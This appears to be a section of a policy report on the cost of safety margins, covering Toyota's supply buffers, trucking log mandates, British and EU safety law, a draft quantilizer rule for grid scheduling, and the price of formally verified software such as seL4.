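Hospitals borrowed lean management from carmakers. The best-known carmaking version is Toyota's just-in-time production. Carmakers compete for customers, and regulators usually don't tell them how much spare stock to hold, so their history shows when competing firms choose to pay for a safety margin.

### Just-in-time production and the cost of a buffer

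A car has more than 30,000 parts, and Toyota says it keeps only the minimum number of each beside the assembly line. When workers use some, the previous stage replaces them from its own small store, then makes just enough to refill that store. The same process extends back through the suppliers. Stock ties up money and takes up space. When a factory keeps little of it, problems with unreliable machines and suppliers show up quickly, but a failed delivery also stops production quickly.

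Suppose a carmaker builds 90,000 cars every three months and loses $4,000 of profit for each car it can't build. Once in 25 years, on average, a supplier's factory burns down and halts production for three months. The expected loss is

4% × 90,000 × $4,000 = $14.4 million a year.

The carmaker could hold three months' stock of the parts that might run out. Storage, interest and obsolescence cost it 20% of the stock's value each year.

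| Stock held | Value of the stock | Holding cost per year | Holding cost per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical chips, at $100 per car | $9 million | $1.8 million | $5 |
| All parts, at $15,000 per car | $1.35 billion | $270 million | $750 |

Stocking the chips costs far less than the expected loss, and would still cost only half the expected loss if the stoppage came once in 100 years. Stocking every part costs about 19 times the expected loss. The carmaker therefore needs to know in advance which parts could stop production. If it picks the wrong ones, it pays the holding cost and still loses the $360 million. The example also assumes that no buyer waits. If half of them did, the expected loss would be $7.2 million.

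*Spread Too Thin* (Ortiz, 2022) found that US firms using just-in-time inventory had higher and steadier sales but suffered more from natural disasters. In its model of the whole economy, just-in-time raises firms' value by 1.3% but deepens the fall in output after an unexpected shock by about 15%. The 2023 version reports an 8.8% gain in profits in normal times, compared with an economy like that of the 1970s and 1980s. The two gains don't conflict, because they measure different things against different baselines.

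### Toyota before and after the 2011 earthquake

For years, Toyota relied on recovering quickly from disruptions instead of holding stock. *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015) describes a 1997 fire at Aisin Seiki, which made 80% to 90% of Toyota's supply of several brake parts. The fire stopped 22 of Toyota's 30 assembly lines for three days. Other suppliers quickly began making the parts, and production returned to normal within six days. Toyota then decided to keep a single supplier because a second one would have cost too much. In 2007, an earthquake damaged a piston ring maker and stopped every Toyota plant for three days, and the suppliers again recovered quickly.

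The earthquake of 11 March 2011 closed all of Toyota's Japanese plants for two weeks. Most of them were undamaged but lacked parts, and Toyota needed a week just to list the 500 parts that would be hard to get. It knew its suppliers and their suppliers, but generally not the firms further up the supply chain.

One of those firms was Renesas, which made microcontrollers, the chips that run a car's engine, brakes and steering. Toyota had deliberately spread its electronics purchases across suppliers, cutting the share it bought from its main supplier, Denso, from 74% in 1992 to 44% in 2007. After the earthquake it turned out that all these suppliers bought the same microcontrollers from one Renesas factory, which had been wrecked. Like the six gas plants on one pipeline, the suppliers all depended on a single source. Honda had the same problem. In May 2011 Toyota and Honda each built less than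 half as many cars in Japan as a year earlier, while Nissan was already back to normal.

Matsuo finds it hard to believe that nobody at Toyota knew. He had advised Renesas's predecessor companies until 2010, so he knew the industry well but was not a complete outsider. A second source was expensive because carmakers wanted fewer than one defective chip in a million, and because software written for one chip would not run properly on another. As many as 2,500 people a day, many of them from other companies, helped to rebuild the factory. It restarted production in three months instead of the expected six, which was still too long despite Toyota's exceptional ability to repair things.

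Toyota then mapped its suppliers, and by early 2012 had identified 1,500 sites that supplied its parts, according to Automotive Logistics. The resulting database, RESCUE, held information on about 6,800 items by 2016 (Toyota, *Five Years on*, 2016). Toyota says the database cut the time to locate the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours (Barrett, *How Toyota kept making cars when the chips were down*, 2021). When an earthquake struck Niigata in June 2019, Toyota needed half a day to confirm that its parts suppliers had escaped damage (The Japan Times, 2019).

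Toyota also required suppliers to hold between two and six months' worth of chips, depending on how long a new order would take. According to Shirouzu's *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*, Toyota normally demands annual price cuts from its suppliers, but lets them keep part of the cut in return for holding the stock. Toyota thus bears at least some of the cost through an ordinary contract, rather than as a separate item that a later manager could easily remove. According to Supply Chain Digest, Toyota asked suppliers in earthquake-prone areas either to spread production over several sites or to hold extra stock, and it planned common parts for different models so that a second factory would have enough orders to survive.

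### Seven good months in 2021

A surge in demand for electronics, a cold snap in Texas and another fire at Renesas left carmakers short of chips in 2021. GM cut production by 278,000 vehicles up to May, and Ford halved its global output in the second quarter. Toyota's North American plants ran at 90% of capacity through June. In the second quarter, Toyota outsold GM in the United States for the first time, and it was still ahead at the end of the year, Fortune (2022) reports.

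The stocks probably explain much of Toyota's success. One supplier, Harman, was already short of some chips in November 2020 but had to keep enough for at least four months of Toyota's orders, Shirouzu's source said. Toyota had also designed and made some of its own chips for three decades, so its engineers understood chips better than most of their rivals did. A comparison of a few large carmakers can't separate the effects of the stocks and the expertise.

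The protection ran out in August 2021, when Toyota cut its planned output for September by 360,000 vehicles, or about 40% (The Japan Times (2021)). Three weeks later it cut another 70,000 from September and 330,000 from October, and lowered its forecast for the year from 9.3 million vehicles to 9 million (Toyota's *Changes to Production Plans for September and October 2021* (2021)). COVID-19 had closed suppliers in Southeast Asia, and chips were getting scarcer too. A few months' stock of chips can't replace other parts from a closed factory or cover a year-long shortage.

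Toyota left its profit forecast at 2.5 trillion yen, so shareholders hardly suffered from the cuts, but customers had to wait for their cars. In June 2026 Toyota was cutting overseas output again, by about 100,000 vehicles through February 2027, because conflict in the Middle East had disrupted shipping and high fuel prices had reduced demand (Xinhua's *Toyota to further cut overseas output amid supply disruptions, weak demand*). Stockpiling parts doesn't help much with either problem.

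Toyota accepted this loss without a mandate because a stoppage hurts Toyota itself and it had just experienced one. After the 1997 fire, which stopped production for only days, it had declined to pay for a second source. A company might likewise adopt mild optimization after an accident it could trace to an overconfident plan, but most of the harms that mild optimization is meant to prevent haven't happened yet.

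### Whether the buffers lasted

After 2020, many firms promised to hold more inventory. In 2021, Supply Chain Dive reported that a Gartner survey had found some interest in this among supply-chain managers, but several large companies' inventories had already returned to their normal share of sales. Records of what firms held are better evidence than survey answers, because managers can express interest without their firms holding more inventory.

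*Global Sourcing and Firm Inventory during the Pandemic* follows Japanese manufacturers from early 2015 to mid-2021 using a quarterly government survey. Importers already held more stock than other firms before the pandemic, and during it they raised their stocks of intermediate inputs significantly and persistently. This was especially true of the firms that relied most on imports and of multinationals whose supplies from China had failed. The data end while supply chains were still disrupted, so they can't show whether firms kept the extra stock afterwards.

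US figures run to 2026 but combine all businesses, including shops. The ratio in the table is the value of inventories divided by one month's sales. The figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Business* (2026) and, for earlier months, from YCharts' *US Business Inventory/Sales Ratio* (2026) and Haver Analytics' *U.S. Business Inventories Continue to Rise*.

| Month | Inventories as a multiple of monthly sales |
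|---|---|
| November 2021 | 1.26 |
| August 2022 | 1.33 |
| November 2024 | 1.40 |
| November 2025 | 1.37 |
| January 2026 | 1.35 |
| May 2026 | 1.28 |

The ratio was low in 2021 because firms couldn't get goods. It recovered as deliveries resumed, but by May 2026 it had fallen nearly to its 2021 level. A separate quarterly ratio of stocks to sales from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) also fell, from 2.32 in early 2025 to 2.20 at the end of that year.

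The ratio also falls when sales jump, and it includes goods that nobody wants to buy as well as deliberate buffers. Some firms may well have kept large buffers while others cut theirs. The German forestry-equipment seller BaSt-Ing, for example, raised its stock of some parts from one or two months' worth to six (Fox Business' *Companies grapple with post-pandemic inventories dilemma*). Still, if larger buffers had become widespread and lasted, the ratio would probably not have dropped so close to its level during the shortage.

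The economist Carreras Valle told the Minneapolis Fed that firms hedge against the level of risk they expect, since insuring against the worst case would be "incredibly costly". Firms may therefore cut their buffers in quiet years, when they expect less risk. If the carmaker in the example lowers its estimate of a stoppage from once in 25 years to once in 250, it will sell its $9 million of chips, which no inspector requires it to keep.

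### Too little resilience, or too much

Firms may also choose too small a buffer because they don't count other firms' losses. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) models a large network in which each firm needs several inputs. Any supply relationship can fail, so firms protect themselves by using several suppliers and paying to strengthen each relationship.

A small example shows how such a network can collapse. Suppose every firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. A relationship works with probability x, and a supplier can deliver only if it received its own inputs. In a very long supply chain, the share of firms that can produce, r, then satisfies

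r = [1 − (1 − x·r)²]².

When x is 0.90, 97% of firms can produce, and when x is 0.85, 86% can. Below 27/32, or about 0.844, the only solution is r = 0, so production stops. Just above that threshold, a shock that weakens every relationship by one percentage point can halt the whole network, although no single firm looks badly run.

Elliott and colleagues call a network fragile when its total output is highly sensitive to small shocks. They prove that networks of intermediate productivity become fragile when each firm acts in its own interest, and that this outcome is always inefficient. A firm that strengthens its relationships also protects its customers and their customers, who don't pay it for this protection. Mild optimization may have the same problem, because a carrier that avoids a fragile plan also protects shippers further down the chain.

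In the model of *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility* (2026), firms can eliminate the risk of collapse if they can quickly move orders to other suppliers. Toyota was able to move orders quickly for brake parts in 1997, but not for microcontrollers in 2011.

A government could respond by subsidizing backup suppliers. In *Supply Chain Resilience*, Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023) find that this is the best available policy if buyers react equally strongly to a given percentage price change at every price. If buyers become more sensitive as prices rise, which is plausible for many goods, firms may spend too much on resilience, and the government may do better to discourage them from using several suppliers.

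A firm can overspend on resilience because producing through a disruption lets it keep customers who would otherwise have gone to its rivals. Suppose a contract with a backup supplier costs a carmaker $10 million a year and brings in $12 million of expected profit, $5 million of which rivals would otherwise have made. The carmaker will sign, but firms as a whole gain only $7 million before the contract's cost, so it is worthwhile for society only if buyers gain at least $3 million from steadier supply and lower prices.

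Part of Toyota's success in 2021 came from winning American customers who would otherwise have bought from GM. A firm would not gain customers this way from mild optimization that mainly protects bystanders.

### Route planning at UPS

Logistics firms can absorb less inefficiency than Toyota. For a delivery company with a 3% margin, a 2% cost increase would eliminate about two-thirds of its profit, and better routes save enough money for competitors to notice.

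The parcel carrier UPS spent more than $295 million on ORION, which plans daily routes for 55,000 US drivers, and expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year (*UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*). ORION cuts the typical route by six to eight miles a day, and each mile saved per driver per day is worth $50 million a year, according to FreightWaves' *FreightTech 25*. If these figures, which come from UPS itself, are right, a mild optimizer that made each route one mile longer would cost UPS $50 million a year, or a sixth of the lower estimate of ORION's savings.

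ORION does not purely minimize cost. It uses a heuristic search, which looks for good routes without proving they are the best. It also keeps routes fairly consistent from day to day, and drivers can depart from the plan when they see something better (Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*). Staying close to familiar routes is a little like drawing from a trusted base distribution, but UPS did it to get drivers and managers to accept the system, not to guard against hidden dangers. ORION therefore shows that a large carrier will accept some extra miles for a practical benefit it can see, which is a much easier case than mild optimization.

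Delivery deadlines also limit the search. ORION treats service commitments, such as a fixed arrival time for next-day air packages, as constraints on the route (Dataversity). Some freight contracts also deduct a fee for late delivery.

Suppose a carrier makes $30 on a load and pays $150 if it arrives late. The optimizer picks a tight schedule with a predicted 2% chance of arriving late. But the map omits some roadworks, so the truck is late 20% of the time, and the fees average $30 a load, which leaves no profit. A looser schedule that costs $10 more and is late 4% of the time would leave an average profit of $14. The fee gives the carrier a good reason to distrust very tight schedules. It also gives the driver a reason to speed, and other people on the road bear part of that risk.

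### Driving hours and electronic logs

The United States has limited the working hours of interstate truck drivers since 1937, and carriers and drivers have evaded the limits for just as long, according to *‘Data Driven’ Review*. The limits in effect require every carrier to give up some output for safety. While drivers kept their own paper logs, a carrier that tolerated false entries could promise faster deliveries than an honest one.

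In 2012 Congress required trucks to have an electronic logging device, connected to the engine, that records driving time. The limits on drivers' hours stayed the same. The requirement took partial effect in 2017 and full effect in 2019. The Department of Transportation estimated in 2015 that the requirement would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. The department's trucking regulator put the cost at about $1.8 billion a year and the benefits at about $3 billion, of which about $2.4 billion came from reduced paperwork. On these figures, the expected safety benefit alone would not have covered the cost. A mandate for mild optimization would have no such savings to make up the difference, and would probably create more paperwork.

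Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, used data from about four million roadside inspections, together with crash records, to test the effects of the electronic logging device mandate for truck drivers. Most large carriers had installed the devices before they had to, so the mandate could change small carriers' behaviour most. Compliance with the hours limits improved greatly. But drivers also sped more, and the mandate may have contributed to an overall increase in crashes, according to a summary by the University of Arkansas. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the government can't confirm that the devices have made roads safer.

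Many drivers are paid by the mile, which explains the speeding. Suppose a driver has 600 miles to cover and ten hours left, so 60 miles an hour is enough. A warehouse then keeps the truck waiting for an hour. The driver could record that hour as rest in a paper log and still drive for ten hours, but an electronic log leaves only nine, so the driver has to average 67 miles an hour or lose some of the day's pay. A tired driver at 60 may be safer or more dangerous than a rested one at 67, and the regulator's estimate depended on whether fatigue or the extra speed had the larger effect.

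The law also exempts trucks with engines from before 2000 from the device requirement. Spot Inc.'s *EFFECTS OF THE ELD MANDATE* notes that it remained unclear after the study whether some carriers had switched to older trucks to avoid the device. Few carriers would buy an old truck just for this, because old trucks pollute more and break down more often, but a firm close to failure might.

The devices solved the enforcement problem for the quantity they measure. But a device that measured search equally well would not change drivers' incentives. If a mandate for mild optimization made routes 2% longer while delivery deadlines and pay per load stayed the same, some drivers would drive faster to make up the time.

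## What safety laws and technical standards require

Limits on driving hours and minimum nurse-to-patient ratios make an operator give up output, and each sets a quantity that an inspector can count. Other safety rules impose a general duty, and a calculation determines how much the operator must do to meet it. Either kind of rule could make an operator accept a less efficient plan, but the rules that apply to automated planning mostly require evidence that the system works and separate protection in case it fails.

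### Reasonable practicability in Britain

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Specialists usually speak of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, says in its guide *ALARP "at a glance"* that the two phrases are interchangeable except in formal legal documents.

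The test comes from a 1949 case, Edwards v. National Coal Board. The owner of a workplace must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and can refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must therefore spend on safety past the point where cost equals benefit.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns this into a ratio. A company can refuse a measure if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor", which starts at 1 and rises with the risk. In the checklist's example, an explosion at a chemical plant could kill 20 people. Eliminating the risk would avoid expected casualties valued at £9,283 over 25 years, at 2003 values. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

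This example uses a factor of 3 and the delivery company from the earlier examples, now with revenue of £100 million. Mild optimization costs the company £1.94 million a year. It is assumed to prevent some fatal crashes, and each prevented death is assumed to be worth £2 million.

| Deaths prevented per year | Benefit per year | Cost ÷ benefit | Worth it if cost must not exceed benefit? | Required with a factor of 3? |
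|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | £2.0 million | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 | £0.8 million | 2.4 | No | Yes |
| 0.3 | £0.6 million | 3.2 | No | Probably not |

The last row is marked "probably" because HSE warns that the inputs can be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. A ratio of 3.2 would be weak grounds for refusing unless the company had used cautious estimates. A ratio above 9 would be much stronger grounds.

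ORR, the rail regulator, tells companies to judge whether a safety measure's cost is disproportionate separately for each activity, even if they own many similar pieces of equipment. A company therefore can't justify rejecting a measure by adding up its cost across the whole fleet.

HSE lets a company count continuing production losses, including efficiency losses, as a cost. The company can count only the costs it bears itself, but it must count safety benefits to everybody. A carrier that suffers only a tenth of the damage it causes must therefore count the full benefit of preventing that damage, at least for deaths and injuries.

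Electricity buyers pay nearly all of an ISO's efficiency loss, so the ISO's own sacrifice would be close to zero, and it could hardly call that grossly disproportionate. A lawyer could make this argument, but it isn't settled law, because a court might well count the £100 million on electricity bills as part of the sacrifice.

The larger difficulty is that the calculation needs an estimate of the risk, and nobody can estimate how many deaths come from dangers that nobody has listed. Those dangers are the main reason to limit the search. Good practice offers a way around this, because HSE doesn't accept a cost-benefit argument against relevant good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. If engineers came to regard mild optimization as good practice, an operator would have to show that full optimization was equally safe. At the moment, though, good practice in power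 scheduling is to get as close to the optimum as time allows.

The duty is also under political pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which advised the UK government, reported that the way people interpret ALARP encourages risk aversion and adds cost and time. It later recommended that ministers direct the nuclear regulators on how to interpret ALARP, according to Pinsent Masons. The government accepted all the recommendations in principle and issued guidance containing nine principles, the law firm Burges Salmon (2025) reports.

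### Integrity levels and assurance levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, requires designers to work out from each hazard how reliable the protection must be. Suppose pressure in a gas plant would reach a dangerous level once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate an accident once in 5,000 years. The protective system may then fail at most 10/5,000, or 0.2%, of the times it is needed.

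The standard sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below. For protection that a plant seldom needs, SIL 1 allows a failure rate of 1% to 10%, and SIL 4 allows 0.001% to 0.01%. The gas plant needs SIL 2.

Designers often use redundancy to meet the target. Two shut-off valves that each fail 3% of the time would both fail 0.09% of the time if their failures were independent. But if 5% of each valve's failures come from a cause that disables both, the figure rises to about 0.23% and the design misses its target. IEC 61508 requires designers to allow for such common causes.

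Higher levels also call for more rigorous testing and more independent assessment. The standard's software tables advise against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This restricts where engineers use AI but doesn't limit how hard a planner searches. An owner can also put the safety function in separate equipment and leave the planner unchanged. In Britain the owner must still meet the general duty, and the 61508 Association's *ALARP Guidance* (2019) includes cost-benefit analysis in its discussion of ALARP.

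Aviation regulators accept DO-178C, published in 2011, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. It assigns each program a level based on the worst effect a failure could have, from loss of the aircraft (level A) to no effect on safety (level E). Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. At level A, testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule such as "warn the pilot if A is true and either B or C is true", this takes at least four tests.

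Suppose a flight computer chooses the route that burns the least fuel, and its requirements omit an icing hazard. The program could still pass every test, because the tests check it against those requirements. Aircraft makers do separate safety assessments to find missing requirements, but these also depend on somebody thinking of the hazard.

Both standards are expensive to meet, but most of the expense comes before the system enters service. Afterwards, the planner can look for the cheapest plan every day. A company that has paid for certification has therefore shown that it can bear a large fixed cost, but not that it can accept slightly worse results indefinitely.

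### The EU AI Act in operations

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

Most of the duties fall on the supplier. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them as far as is technically feasible through design. It must make the system appropriately accurate and publish how it measured this. The system must cope with faults, for example by switching to a backup, and a person must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. The operator must follow the instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

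A regulator could perhaps read the duty to reduce risk through design as including a limit on search. But that duty applies only to foreseeable risks, and a quantilizer is most useful against unforeseeable ones. The accuracy duty might even discourage the use of one, because a quantilizer will score worse than a full optimizer if the supplier's published measure is the predicted saving on fuel.

It is doubtful whether a scheduling program falls under these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as a component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure or malfunction endangers them. A system used only for the non-safety aspects of performance optimization doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

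If the pipeline fails, the scheduler that relied on all six plants has still done what its supplier intended, so it would be hard to call its behavior a malfunction. If a separate verifier checks each schedule, the supplier can argue that only the verifier is a safety component.

Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 support the same conclusion. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), they classify AI that looks for anomalies to monitor grid stability as high-risk, but not AI that optimizes the grid by forecasting demand, provided that other systems handle the core safety functions. The high-risk classification also applies only if the operator is an organisation that its government has formally designated as a "critical entity". The guidelines aren't binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law.

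The amendment also delayed the start of the duties for the critical-infrastructure group from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS.

A system already in use on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly or a public authority uses it. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private grid company that installs its software in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore avoid the duties for years.

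Hospitals and freight carriers aren't on the critical-infrastructure list. Software that plans beds, operating theatres or delivery routes is thus outside it, however many people depend on the result. Some neighbouring uses do qualify by other routes:

- AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency is high-risk under its own heading, and AI in medical devices can be high-risk under product law.
- A program that assigns shifts or deliveries on the basis of workers' individual behaviour or traits can be high-risk as an employment tool.
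- Warehouse machines fall under the EU's machinery law. The Commission has to add requirements there for AI safety components, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026).

### Standards in preparation and California's audit laws

Technical standards are supposed to turn the AI Act's general duties into tests that an engineer can run. A supplier that follows an approved European standard is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards on subjects such as risk and quality management, but the work is late, and the European Union cites the delay as one reason for the 2026 amendment. The amended Act requires the Commission to request further standards to cover the AI Act and product safety laws together. In aviation, the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a standard for machine learning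 in aircraft.

A standard on robustness could list mild optimization as an accepted method. This would bind few operators in the EU, since most planning software isn't high-risk. It might have more effect in Britain, where a published standard helps show what good practice is.

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up, by 1 January 2028, a process for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under its text, nobody who develops, deploys or operates AI has to hire one or undergo an audit (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors can't audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, and registered ones must meet rules on independence (CalMatters' *AB 1405*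 (2026)).

Under an earlier version of SB 813, a court hearing a lawsuit over injury or damage would have presumed that a developer with a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). Under the final version, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

| Rule | Duties of developers and suppliers | Duties of operators |
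|---|---|---|
| British safety duty | Make equipment for use at work safe, so far as is reasonably practicable | Reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate |
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Manage risks; make the system accurate, robust and open to human control | Follow instructions, supervise, monitor, keep logs |
| California's frontier AI law | The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework | None |
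| SB 813 and AB 1405 | None, unless they also audit AI | None, unless they also audit AI |

The California laws may still matter later. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that they were a first step towards audit requirements. A rule on mild optimization would need auditors who can rerun a program and check its random draws, and a register of auditors would at least make them easier to find.

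### A draft rule

No rule described above limits how hard a planner may search. The following draft rule sets such a limit for a grid operator, which is the easiest case because it makes one large plan a day.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Scope | The rule covers the day-ahead schedule of any grid that serves more than a million people. |
| Metric | The concentration factor is the highest ratio, over all schedules, of the chance that the software chooses a schedule to the chance that the approved base distribution produces it. |
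| Threshold | The factor must not exceed 10 for the day's schedule as a whole. |
| Evidence | Before each draw, the operator gives an auditor its program and data. The program takes all its random choices from a number that an outside body publishes afterwards. The operator logs manual changes and reports the cost of the cheapest schedule it can find. |
| Exemption | If supply is at immediate risk, dispatchers may write the schedule themselves, but may not switch to full optimization. They must explain why within one working day. |

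The metric is the quantilizer's 1/q, and compliance doesn't require anyone to calculate the probability of every possible schedule. The program draws 1,000 schedules from the base distribution, ranks them by cost, and picks one of the cheapest 100 at random. Each of the 1,000 draws has a chance γ(a) of being schedule a, and the program then picks any given draw with a chance of at most 1/100. So

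P(a) ≤ 1,000 × γ(a) × 1/100 = 10γ(a).

The exemption is narrow on purpose, since an emergency is a bad time to let the software search harder.

### Objections from operators and regulators

An operator would ask whether a randomly drawn schedule is secure, since every schedule it runs must still satisfy N-1. Suppose half the draws break a limit, and the program replaces them until it has 1,000 good ones. Each good schedule is then twice as likely to appear, which doubles the factor to 20. The program should instead leave the failures among the 1,000 and rank them last. On a very difficult day, though, fewer than 100 may pass, and the operator would have to use the exemption. Operators could fairly object that they can't follow the rule when they most need a good plan.

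They could also point out that a more expensive schedule may burn more fuel and pollute more. British regulators already have a principle for this in HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which subtracts from a measure's benefit any risk it transfers to other people.

Cost recovery is easier to deal with, because a regulator that required mild optimization could hardly disallow the expense of complying. The requirement would probably belong among the mandatory grid standards, since AI law doesn't cover most optimizers.

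Regulators' most serious objection would be about the base distribution, and the draft has no good answer to it. The draft assumes a stock of schedules that people have reason to trust, but a modern ISO's recent schedules came from a cost-minimizing solver. If the solver ran all six plants on 30% of past days, a base distribution learned from those days will do the same, and a ceiling of ten times that rate would be 300%, which limits nothing. Schedules from before the solver were written for a different grid. Dispatchers could write new ones by hand in a simulator, but this would be slow and might not produce enough of them.

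The day-ahead limit also doesn't cover the software that adjusts output every five minutes. Once the six plants are on, that software can still push them as hard as their limits allow. Extending the rule to each adjustment would weaken the quantilizer's bound with every decision, so a regulator would probably have to rely on ordinary safety margins for these adjustments.

Suppose the rule costs $108 million a year, the earlier estimate for a 1% loss on a grid the size of PJM, and a major blackout does $5 billion of damage. The rule breaks even if it prevents one blackout every 46 years. With a disproportion factor of 3, preventing one every 139 years is enough to justify it. We can't distinguish these two rates with only a few decades of records, so the threshold of 10 would rest on judgment, like the one-day-in-ten-years standard.

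The operator could at least measure the cost before anyone commits to the rule. Every day for a year, it would draw a mild schedule and record what that schedule would have cost, but run the ordinary one. This would show whether the loss is nearer 0.1% or 3%, and how often fewer than 100 schedules pass. It would provide very little evidence about how many blackouts the rule prevents.

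## Procurement records and the price of verified software

A public buyer can write its own conditions into its next contract without waiting for a rule like that draft. It can also turn down the lowest bid, as long as it announces its conditions and its method of choosing in advance. As customers, governments could therefore absorb some of the cost of safer AI. They have already paid for software with mathematical proofs of its behaviour, but most of that cost is a one-time expense, while mild optimization costs money every day.

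### Ways to pay more than the lowest price

The simplest way for a buyer to require verified software is to set a minimum specification. The buyer rejects any bid that lacks, say, a machine-checked proof that every schedule respects the grid's limits, and takes the cheapest bid left. Within that contract, this works like a uniform mandate, since no bidder can gain by leaving out the proof. But if only one supplier can provide the proof, that supplier can charge a very high price.

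Quality-weighted scoring gives each bid points for its price and for features such as safety, and the bid with the highest total wins. A supplier can then charge more for a safer product, up to a limit.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet or that suppliers don't make in large enough quantities. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Suppliers received up to $7 a dose at first, and agreed to charge no more than $3.50 afterwards. Twenty utilities could similarly each promise to pay $60,000 above the normal price for scheduling software with an approved proof. A supplier that spent an extra $1 million on the proof would gain $200,000 if it succeeded, and the utilities would pay nothing if it failed.

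### A tender with a 15% premium

Suppose a publicly owned utility wants new scheduling software. A conventional system costs $10 million and a verified one costs $11.5 million. The utility calculates each bid's price score as

100 × lowest price / bid price,

which gives the conventional system 100 points and the verified one 87.0. For safety, its assessors give the conventional system 60 points and the verified one 90. If w is the weight on safety, each bid's total is (1 − w) × price score + w × safety score.

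| Weight on safety | Verified system | Conventional system | Winner | Highest premium at which the verified system could win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.6 | 92.0 | Conventional | 8% |
| 30% | 87.9 | 88.0 | Conventional | Just under 15% |
| 40% | 88.2 | 84.0 | Verified | 25% |

The verified system wins if the weight on safety is above 30.3%, but that threshold depends on how the buyer scores safety and price, which attracts less attention than the weight itself. If the assessors see little difference between the systems and give the conventional one 80 points for safety, the verified system needs a safety weight of 57%. Some buyers give the cheapest bid 100 points for price and the most expensive bid none. With that formula and the original safety scores, the verified system needs a safety weight of 77%.

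### The cost of verifying seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its developers wrote a formal specification of what the kernel should do. They then proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do this, using software that checks every step of the proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report the effort.

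| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable tools and proof libraries | 9 |
| Specifications and proofs for seL4 itself | 11.5 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The whole seL4 project cost $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimate that a second kernel could reuse the tools and would take 8 person-years, or $127 a line, about twice a standard estimate for a conventional kernel. The Ganssle Group says most firmware, the software built into devices, costs $20 to $40 a line. But the industry's rule of thumb for a demanding security certification was $1,000 a line, even though that certification requires less proof than seL4 has.

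These figures make a 15% premium plausible if the verified part is small. Suppose the utility's software has 200,000 lines and costs $30 a line to write, or $6 million in total. Verifying the 10,000 most critical lines at $127 each, instead of writing them conventionally, adds $970,000, or 16%. At $362 a line, verification adds 55%. Verifying much more of the program could be far more expensive, because effort grows roughly with the square of the code's size, according to *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team.

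Verification also has recurring costs. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, notes that one new feature in seL4 took about a person-year to re-verify. The verified kernel needed 227 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 188 for the fastest unverified version. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but repeating the proof for every small speed gain may not be worthwhile.

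### A helicopter under attack

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested whether such proofs could protect real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Security Affairs reported an estimated cost of $60 million over four years. In 2013, attackers hired by DARPA broke into Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter and could have crashed it.

Engineers moved the helicopter's mission software onto seL4 in stages. They first ran the old software in a virtual machine (a simulated computer), then divided it into isolated parts. They rewrote the most critical parts but left the camera software on ordinary Linux. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while attackers controlled the camera software, but they couldn't affect the flight.

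According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Boeing's own engineers did most of this work, and the method can cost less than traditional testing. The cost claim comes from seL4's developers, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The design is promising for guaranteed-safe AI because a small verified program could check the schedules of a large unverified planner, though the program would check only for the dangers included in its specification.

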